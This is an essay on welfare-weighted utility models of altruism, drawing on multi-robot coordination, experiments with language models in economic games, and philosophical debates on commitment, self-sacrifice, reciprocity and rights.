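Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply Hamilton's rule to robots heading for separate destinations. They replace reproductive success with progress towards a goal, and relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of one's own. If Ana's robot has a task of importance 1 and Dan's has a task of importance 3, Ana's robot gives a weight of 3 to the progress of Dan's, and Dan's gives a weight of one third to the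 progress of Ana's. Unlike genetic relatedness, the weight can be greater than 1. The two weights always multiply to 1, so both robots rank outcomes by the same importance-weighted total, like members of a team with agreed priorities.

The cost cannot be subtracted directly from the benefit because the two have different units. When a robot turns aside, it immediately approaches its own goal more slowly, so its cost is a change in speed, measured in metres per second. In the model, robots that get too close push each other apart, and turning aside changes the distance between them, which gradually changes the strength of the push. The neighbour's benefit is therefore an acceleration, measured in metres per second squared.

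Butler and Egerstedt solve this by measuring both effects at the level of acceleration. They take the second time derivative of half the squared distance from each robot to its goal. The terms that depend on a robot's own command count as its cost, and those that depend on a neighbour's command count as the help or harm from that neighbour. This method requires each robot to estimate how its own command is about to change and to know the positions of its neighbours' neighbours.

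They prove that if influence between robots is mutual and every robot follows the rule, the others' progress outweighs any robot's movement away from its goal, when each robot's movement is weighted by its importance. In a simulation with eight robots, they gave one an importance of a million, another a thousand and the rest 1. The others kept out of the first robot's way, and some moved away from their own goals to do so.

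The solution makes the units consistent for robots that all want to get somewhere, but it gives a designer no way to compare a metre of progress for a robot carrying a parcel with a metre for one carrying a patient. Butler and Egerstedt take the importance values as given. The earlier *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) handles the same problem by requiring all agents to share one table of how good each consequence is. In its example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that the slower one needs 20 units of time to pass and the faster one needs 10. Each vehicle starts with a utility of 1 and loses 0.01 for each unit it waits. If the slower vehicle goes first, the faster one's utility falls to 0.8. If the faster vehicle goes first, the slower one's falls to 0.9. The agents choose the order with the higher product of utilities, so the faster vehicle goes first. This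 works because someone has already decided that a unit of waiting is equally bad for both vehicles.

### What language models give away

Designers don't set a welfare weight in an ordinary language model, so researchers estimate one from the model's choices in the games that economists use to study people. The model's "own payoff" in these games is only a number in the instructions, which the model can't spend.

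In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, play the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times per setting. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models split it unequally, they tended to give away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more inclined to keep the money.

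Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, fitted a utility function to GPT-4o's choices in fifty sessions of eighteen scenarios, which covered prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. The model's aversion to being ahead was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and its aversion to being behind was 0.18, compared with 0.16. But its choices barely responded to changes in the payoffs, so the 0.67 reflects its average generosity and is a poor guide to what it would do if generosity meant giving up more of its own payoff.

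Some estimates don't fit the behaviour they are meant to describe. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) puts aversion to being behind at 0.454 for a version of Google's Gemma, but reports that the model accepted any positive offer in the ultimatum game. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with that level of aversion would reject offers below about 24% of the total.

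Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted a Fehr–Schmidt function with a softmax rule to dictator-game offers from nine open-weight models, and concluded that nearly all of them dislike inequality more than people do. The offers can't establish how much more, because different penalties can produce the same offers if the strictness of the softmax rule also differs. A model with penalties of 1.5 for being ahead and 1.5 for being behind, and a strictness of 2.5, would make every possible offer exactly as often as a model with penalties of 1 for being ahead and 0.5 for being behind, and a strictness of 5. A cluster of offers around one half does show that the penalty for being ahead is above 0.5, which is higher than either of the average penalties that Cook and colleagues cite for people (0.42 and 0.49).

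### Do the weights survive a change of wording?

Cook and colleagues also described the same game from different points of view. The model either advised player A, took the role of player A in a story told in the third person, or was addressed as "you". Their regressions imply roughly these offers:

| Model | Advises player A | Plays player A | Addressed as "you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
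| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

Mistral Small offers 51% as player A and 29% as "you". It may be reasonable for an adviser to put its client first, but that can't explain this difference. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero. The disguise also made the recipient an institutional buyer, and a person who shares with a stranger might not share with a bank.

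Smaller changes also affect models' choices. Einwiller and colleagues found Gemini far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin", while Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an equal split throughout. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that sadness cues made reasoning models give more. In games about shared resources, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that a model could strongly favour a suggested amount under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing.

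Consistently offering an equal split doesn't necessarily show that a model has a stable concern for the other player. Several models recognise the dictator game and mention research on it when they explain their offers. Phi 4, for example, justified a 40% offer partly by saying that people commonly accept such offers, although the recipient in this game can't reject one.

### From allocation tasks to games with several rounds

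*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether weights estimated from simple choices predict what models do in longer games. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each completed 15 sets of one-off choices, mostly established tests from economics and psychology, and played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. The players contributed to a public good in one game, tried to prevent a shared loss in another, and drew on a resource that could run out in the third. Each game had 500 scenarios.

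In the one-off choices, all three models weighted the partner's payoff about as heavily as their own (a welfare weight of about 1), but in every game the estimated weight was close to zero.

The public goods game shows how large this gap is. If each token contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, contributing one lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.6, which is worthwhile at any weight on the partner's payoff above 0.75 (0.6/0.8). A model with a weight of 1 would contribute everything if it had no other concerns. Muse and Qwen instead kept their own payoffs high and left their partners with little, and Gemma did the same to a lesser degree.

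Poor planning doesn't explain the difference, because it was still there in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for. The way the partner was presented might explain it. The instructions disclosed the rule the partner would follow, so the models may have treated the partner as a mechanism and not as someone who could be better or worse off. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game, and other wordings could give different weights.

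Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in the other games fairly well, so they were not arbitrary. Instructions also had a strong effect. When Abels and colleagues told the models to care only about themselves or only about others, the partner's share of their concern for payoffs averaged 0.05 and 0.93 in the games, close to the intended 0 and 1. Models told to care only about the environment were less consistent, giving it a weight of 0.99 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

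### Built in, trained in or read off

Butler and Egerstedt's robots have a weight in their program, and a designer who knows it can easily work out the effect of new payoffs. Suppose an agent that gives the other player's payoff a weight of 0.75 plays a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating still brings the other player 2 but now lowers the agent's own payoff by 1.8. The threshold for cooperating has risen to 0.9, so the agent should defect. A learning agent with the same weight in its reward might still cooperate, because training may have left it with a habit of doing so.

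Training can also give a model a disposition without an explicit weight in its objective. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) calculated the best choices for two imaginary agents and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the results. One agent was selfish, and the other was partly Kantian, giving some weight to what it would get if everyone acted as it did. The paper reports that a few hundred examples were enough to move the model's estimated utility function towards that of the agent whose choices it was trained on.

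The Kantian agent can easily be mistaken for an altruist. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the Kantian cooperates if its Kantian weight is above one half, and the altruist's welfare weight has the same threshold. With the textbook payoffs, the Kantian's threshold for cooperating with a cooperator is still one half, but the altruist's is two thirds, so an observer would have to change the payoffs to tell them apart.

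It is unclear how far such training carries over to other behaviour. The Kantian version of GPT-4o resisted attempts to break its safety rules much better than the original, scoring 0.84 instead of 0.22, but it made things up just as often. Accounts of a pricing experiment differ. Lu and colleagues report that the selfish version charged less than the original model when the instructions discouraged price cuts, while Chen, Hansen and Lu report that it settled at the monopoly price.

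The weights that Abels and colleagues estimated are different again, because they are an observer's summary of an agent's choices. Villin and Dimitrakakis propose watching an agent in several groups, which could make such a summary more accurate, but only if the agent has a fixed weight.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 46.4% in the dictator game by default, 49.1% when the instructions called it generous and 22.1% when they called it selfish. The researchers combined internal features that differed between the generous and selfish conditions into a single adjustment that they could apply in either direction. In a trust game, where an investor hands money to someone who may return some of it, the model invested 16.4% without the adjustment, 43.2% when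 pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed towards selfishness. The adjustment barely affected its answers to three reasoning puzzles.

These features influence giving, but they don't work like a welfare weight. Pushing the model towards generosity also made it demand more as a responder in the ultimatum game. An agent that cared more about the proposer would accept lower offers, since a rejection leaves both players with nothing. The features seem closer to a norm of fair division than to concern for the other player.

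## What does a weighted utility function leave out?

People keep promises to those they dislike, refuse gifts from those who have insulted them, and leave neighbours alone when they don't want help. A function that adds up weighted payoffs has no obvious way to represent a promise, an insult or a refusal of help. Defenders reply that a utility function can include these if the modeller describes the options carefully enough.

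### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known version of the criticism in *Rational Fools* (1977), which distinguishes two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. A person feels sympathy if someone else's welfare affects their own, for instance if knowing that others are being tortured makes them sick. They act from commitment if they try to stop the torture because they think it is wrong, even though knowing about it makes them no worse off.

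In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says that he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. The reply is a good one if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, since the other boy's pleasure in the large one would please him whoever chose. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of politeness and minded not having the large one.

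Sen first defined commitment as choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act. He then widened the definition to include acts that happen to be best for the agent, provided the agent would have chosen them even if they were not. Suppose Ana drives a sick neighbour to hospital and expects to enjoy the company. She acts from commitment if she would have gone even if she had expected a miserable evening. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, concludes that whether an act is committed depends on the agent's reason for it, not on how the agent expects it to affect their own welfare.

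Commitment can mislead economists who infer people's welfare from their choices. Suppose a Saturday at home would give Ana 10 units of welfare and a Saturday spent campaigning against torture would give her 6, and she campaigns. A ban on campaigning would leave her 4 units better off, though she would be right to object to it. An economist who infers her welfare from her choice will wrongly conclude that the ban would harm her.

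On Peacock's reading, Sen counts an act as sympathetic only if the agent would not perform it without the prospect of feeling better. Pam would rather save Jim from the fire than take a pill that made her believe she had saved him, so on this reading she acts from commitment. But a utility function that depends on Jim's survival can represent her preference. The argument therefore shows that utility need not measure welfare, but it doesn't yet show that a utility function can't represent commitment.

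### All things considered

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends utility functions by defining a preference as a ranking that takes into account everything the agent considers relevant, including duties and promises as well as welfare. Ana prefers campaigning in this sense, so she maximises utility by campaigning. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* adopts the same definition and notes that it leaves no conceptual connection between satisfying a preference and being better off. Economists who accept Hausman's reply can keep assuming that agents maximise utility, but they still can't infer from Ana's choice that a ban would harm her.

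A single ranking also leaves out reasons that matter for prediction. Suppose Ana visits Dan in hospital every week. If she goes because she puts a weight of 0.5 on his welfare, she will stop when a better visitor offers to take her place. If she goes because she promised to, she may keep going until Dan releases her. A ranking of all possible situations would cover both cases, but an economist would need to know her reason to fill it in.

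Sen's remedy was to model people as also ranking their own preference rankings. Someone may prefer meat to vegetables, eat meat, and wish they preferred vegetables. That wish is about which ranking to have, so a ranking of dinners doesn't include it.

In later work, Sen went further and suggested that a committed person can act on goals that are not their own. In his example, a passenger in a window seat on a plane is enjoying the sun when the man in the next seat asks them to lower the blind so that he can see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is silly and that the man would do better to read a newspaper, but lowers the blind.

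The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that nobody can act intentionally without pursuing a goal of their own. On his view, the passenger has acquired the goal of letting the other man do what he wants. This seems right, but it fits any deliberate act, as does the claim that everyone does what they most want. The example also doesn't show that a weighted function fails. A helper with enough nonpaternalistic concern would lower the blind too, because the man prefers to play the game.

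Another philosopher, Hans Bernhard Schmid, thinks Sen's claim makes sense when the goal belongs to a group. A game shows how having a group goal can differ from caring about each member. Two friends who can't contact each other want to meet, either at a café, worth 2 to each, or at a bus station, worth 1 to each. If they go to different places, they get nothing. If each expects the other at the bus station, each does best to go there, even when each puts a weight of 1 on the other's payoff. Friends who ask "what should we do?" will go to the café. Putting more weight on the other's payoff is no substitute for asking that question, because each friend is still choosing the best reply to what the other is likely to do.

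### Can a willing sacrifice make anyone worse off?

If welfare is the satisfaction of all one's preferences, Hausman's broad definition of preference creates a puzzle about self-sacrifice. Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, pointed out that a self-sacrificing act must be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. But a voluntary and informed act is what the agent most wants to do, all things considered. If an agent's interest consists in getting what they most want, no act can meet all three requirements.

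Overvold's example is a father who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only asset is a large life insurance policy. He arranges his own death to look like an accident, and the sons go on to happy lives. The theory Overvold attacks implies that the father did what was best for himself.

Neither a person's own payoff nor her total utility seems to be the same as her welfare. If Ana's total utility is her welfare, no gift she makes willingly and knowingly is a sacrifice. If her own payoff is her welfare, her children's happiness adds nothing to how well her life goes, apart from any pleasure it gives her. Both conclusions seem wrong, so philosophers have tried to separate the desires that count towards a person's welfare from those that don't.

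Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the father's desire that his sons graduate, since they can do so after he is dead. It also excludes my desire for my child to thrive or my team to win. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, finds this exclusion implausible, because a fan's evening is surely better in at least one respect if their team wins.

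The same rule counts some desires that it should exclude. I can't do my duty unless I exist, so the rule counts my desire to do it. If that desire is strong enough, even the act of duty that harms me most would count as a benefit to me. Richard Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* (1991), complained that Overvold's view allows that acting morally may never be against one's interest. He preferred to measure how good an event is for someone by the total gratification it brings them, provided they would still feel it if they knew the facts.

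A similar proposal counts only desires about oneself. In response, *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) gives the example of my desire that *I* help you learn to ride a bicycle, which is partly about me. If I satisfy it by buying you an expensive bicycle, I don't seem to gain as much as I would from satisfying an equally strong desire for something of my own. Another proposal counts only desires that involve real enthusiasm, rather than everything that moves a person to act. But a parent may feel enthusiastic about a sacrifice that will save a child, and a mildly depressed person may pursue things that matter to them without any enthusiasm.

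In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) distinguishes desires by the person for whose sake they are held. A father can want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own, and only a desire he has for his own sake bears on his welfare. Barrett argues that wanting something for someone's sake doesn't just mean wanting it because it is good for them, which might make the account circular. A parent can, for example, want a child to be virtuous for the child's sake while believing that virtue will make the child worse off.

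Barrett's account gives sensible answers, but an observer would struggle to apply it. Suppose the father's desire for his sons' education has a strength of 10 and his desire to go on living, which he has for his own sake, has a strength of 8. He gives up his life in either of these cases:

- If 1 of the 10 is for his own sake, he ends up 7 worse off.
- If 9 of the 10 is for his own sake, he ends up 1 better off, and there was no sacrifice.

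His choice reveals only the combined strength of 10.

Heathwood counts every desire but adds them up over a whole life. The best life for the father is then the one that most satisfies the desires he has as he lives it, which need not be the life he prefers when he makes his choice. Suppose thirty more years would each bring him a net satisfaction of 2, and his regret about college would subtract 10 from the total. Living on is then worth 50, far more than satisfying a single desire of strength 10. Because he knows this and still prefers the shorter life, he makes a real sacrifice.

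Small sacrifices made on the spot are harder for Heathwood's view to explain. Alice wants to go dancing one night but volunteers at a soup kitchen instead, and stays all evening because she thinks it right. If her staying shows that she wants to be there more than at the disco, she seems to be having a better night than she would have had dancing. Heathwood replies that the comparison must use the desires she would have had at the disco, where she would have wanted to keep dancing and might have forgotten about the soup kitchen.

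Mariqueo-Russell thinks this misses how some sacrifices feel. A person who hands out leaflets about air pollution on a sunny day may feel the whole time that they would rather be in the park. On this account, a weaker desire can move us more than a stronger one. If so, Alice and the leafleter may be acting against what they most want, and an observer who infers the strength of people's desires from their choices will sometimes mistake the weaker desire for the stronger one.

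The puzzle also matters to helpers. A mother who skips a meal so that her child can eat prefers the child to have the food. A helper who serves all her preferences will give the food to the child, while one who serves the mother's own welfare will try to get her to eat. Both helpers can claim to care about her, and we can't decide between them by choosing a welfare weight.

### Why the other person acted

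The value of an outcome can also depend on why someone brought it about. In 1993, the economist Matthew Rabin proposed a model in which people want to be kind to those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind. Leaving out the notation for beliefs, a player's utility is

$$U = \text{own payoff} + k_{\text{other}} \times (1 + k_{\text{self}})$$

Here $k_{\text{other}}$ is how kind the player believes the other is being, and $k_{\text{self}}$ is how kind the player is in return. When the player believes the other is being unkind, $k_{\text{other}}$ is negative, and the player gains by making $k_{\text{self}}$ negative too.

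Kindness depends on what else a person could have done. Its measure starts with the payoff the person gives the other, minus a "fair" payoff. This is then divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs the person could have given. The fair payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs they could have given without waste. If the person had no choice, kindness is zero.

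Suppose a proposer offers to keep $8 of $10 and give the responder $2, and expects the responder to accept. Rabin wrote his model for players who move at the same time, so applying it to a single offer is a simplification. If each dollar adds 0.2 to utility, accepting is worth 0.4 to the responder before counting kindness. Accepting leads to the only outcome that wastes no money, so $k_{\text{self}}$ is 0. Refusing leaves the proposer with nothing, so $k_{\text{self}}$ is −1, which makes the kindness term 0. Refusing is therefore always worth 0.

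| What else the proposer could have offered | Proposer's kindness | Utility of accepting | Responder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | (2 − 3.5)/3 = −0.5 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | Refuses |
| Nothing else | 0 | 0.4 | Accepts |
| 10 for the proposer, 0 for the responder | (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | Accepts |

A utility function that depends only on the final payoffs can't produce this pattern. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives an accepted split of 8 and 2 the same value in all three rows, so a responder who follows it would either always accept the split or always refuse it.

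Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. They concluded that models of fairness based only on the distribution of money can't fully explain why people punish unkindness. People may also dislike inequality, and some economists see evidence of both motives in the results.

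Rabin's formula gives the 8–2 offer a kindness of −0.5 whether the proposer's only other choice was an even split or keeping 2 and giving 8. But declining to give away most of the money seems less unkind than declining to share it equally. The model's prediction also depends on the stakes. If each dollar added 1 to utility, accepting would be worth at least 1.5 in every row, and the responder would never refuse.

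Rabin's player still maximises a utility function, so a utility function can account for intentions, but it now takes beliefs about the other person as an input. A modeller could instead keep a function of outcomes and describe them more finely, counting "2 dollars when I could have had 5" and "2 dollars when I could have had nothing" as different outcomes. This works, but the theory stays testable only if the modeller says in advance which details count.

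The recipient's reward therefore doesn't always depend only on the state a planning helper creates. A recipient may be glad when a friend clears a path for them, but resent it when someone clears the same path to show off.

### Rights and consent

An agent can care about everyone equally and still wrong someone. Suppose Dan needs a ladder and Eve has one that she won't lend. Taking it would raise Dan's utility by 4 and lower Eve's by 3. If the effort is negligible, a helper who puts a weight of 1 on each of their utilities gains 1 by taking the ladder. If Eve agreed to lend it, the payoffs could stay the same, but the helper would no longer be wronging her.

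Consent raises a similar problem when only the helper and recipient are involved. Suppose Ana is considering paying off Dan's debt. She believes there is a 90% chance that this would leave him 4 better off by his own standards, and a 10% chance that the humiliation would leave him 10 worse off. His expected gain is 3.6 − 1 = 2.6. Dan then tells her not to do it. If she treats his refusal only as evidence about what he wants, she might lower the 90% to 75%. His expected gain is now 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so she still pays if it costs her little enough.

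Ana is trying to serve Dan's preferences and may well be right about them, so this isn't paternalism in the usual sense. But she ignores his authority to decide. She could count his wish to decide for himself among his preferences. If overriding him makes him a further 2 worse off, the expected gain becomes −1.5 and she leaves the debt alone. But a large enough debt would make the expected gain positive again, so his refusal counts against helping without ruling it out.

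Adding a penalty for wrongs to the function has the same effect. With a penalty of 5, taking Eve's ladder for Dan is worth 4 − 3 − 5 = −4, so the helper leaves it. If three people need the ladder as much as Dan, taking it is worth 12 − 3 − 5 = 4, so the helper takes it. Some people will welcome this result, since most of us think it is permissible to take a ladder without asking to save a life. Others think that no amount of benefit can justify certain wrongs, such as killing one patient to give organs to five.

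It also matters whose wrongs the penalty covers. If it covers everyone's, the helper will steal one ladder to stop two thieves from stealing one each. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of view a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued in 1974 that rights should instead limit what each agent may do. If the penalty covers only the helper's own wrongs, the helper will still steal one ladder today to avoid stealing two next week.

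A designer could penalise only wrongs that the helper commits at the present moment, but this would make the helper's plans time inconsistent. Today, the helper values taking Eve's ladder tomorrow at 1, because the penalty doesn't apply yet, so it spends 0.5 on hiring a van. The next day, it values taking the ladder at −4, so it leaves the ladder and has wasted the 0.5.

An infinite penalty for harming someone means that no finite benefit can justify the harm, but it also makes any risk of that harm intolerable. Driving to a friend's aid involves a tiny chance of injuring a pedestrian, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Such an agent also violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that a small enough chance of a much worse outcome can be worth taking, so no ordinary expected-utility function represents its preferences.

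The remaining approach is to leave the utility function unchanged and remove forbidden actions before maximising. The helper then chooses the best permitted action, and consent from Eve or Dan makes another action permissible. This approach is the closest to how people usually think about rights, but it needs a rule for risk. Suppose the rule forbids any plan with more than a 1% chance of wronging someone. Two errands with a risk of 0.6% each are permissible separately, but a single plan that includes both has a risk of about 1.2%, so whether the helper may run both depends on whether it counts them as one plan or two.

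A modeller can still include the list of forbidden actions in a single utility function by giving a low enough value to outcomes such as "Dan has the ladder because the helper took it without asking". The function then reproduces the modeller's original rules, but the modeller can't use it to judge a new case, because someone must first decide whether the new act is wrong.

Constraints on a helper's actions make it harder for an observer to tell whether the helper cares about the recipient. An observer who sees a helper leave a boulder in a recipient's way will usually conclude that the helper doesn't care. But if the recipient had asked the helper not to move the boulder, and the observer knew that a caring helper would comply, leaving it there would be almost no evidence either way.
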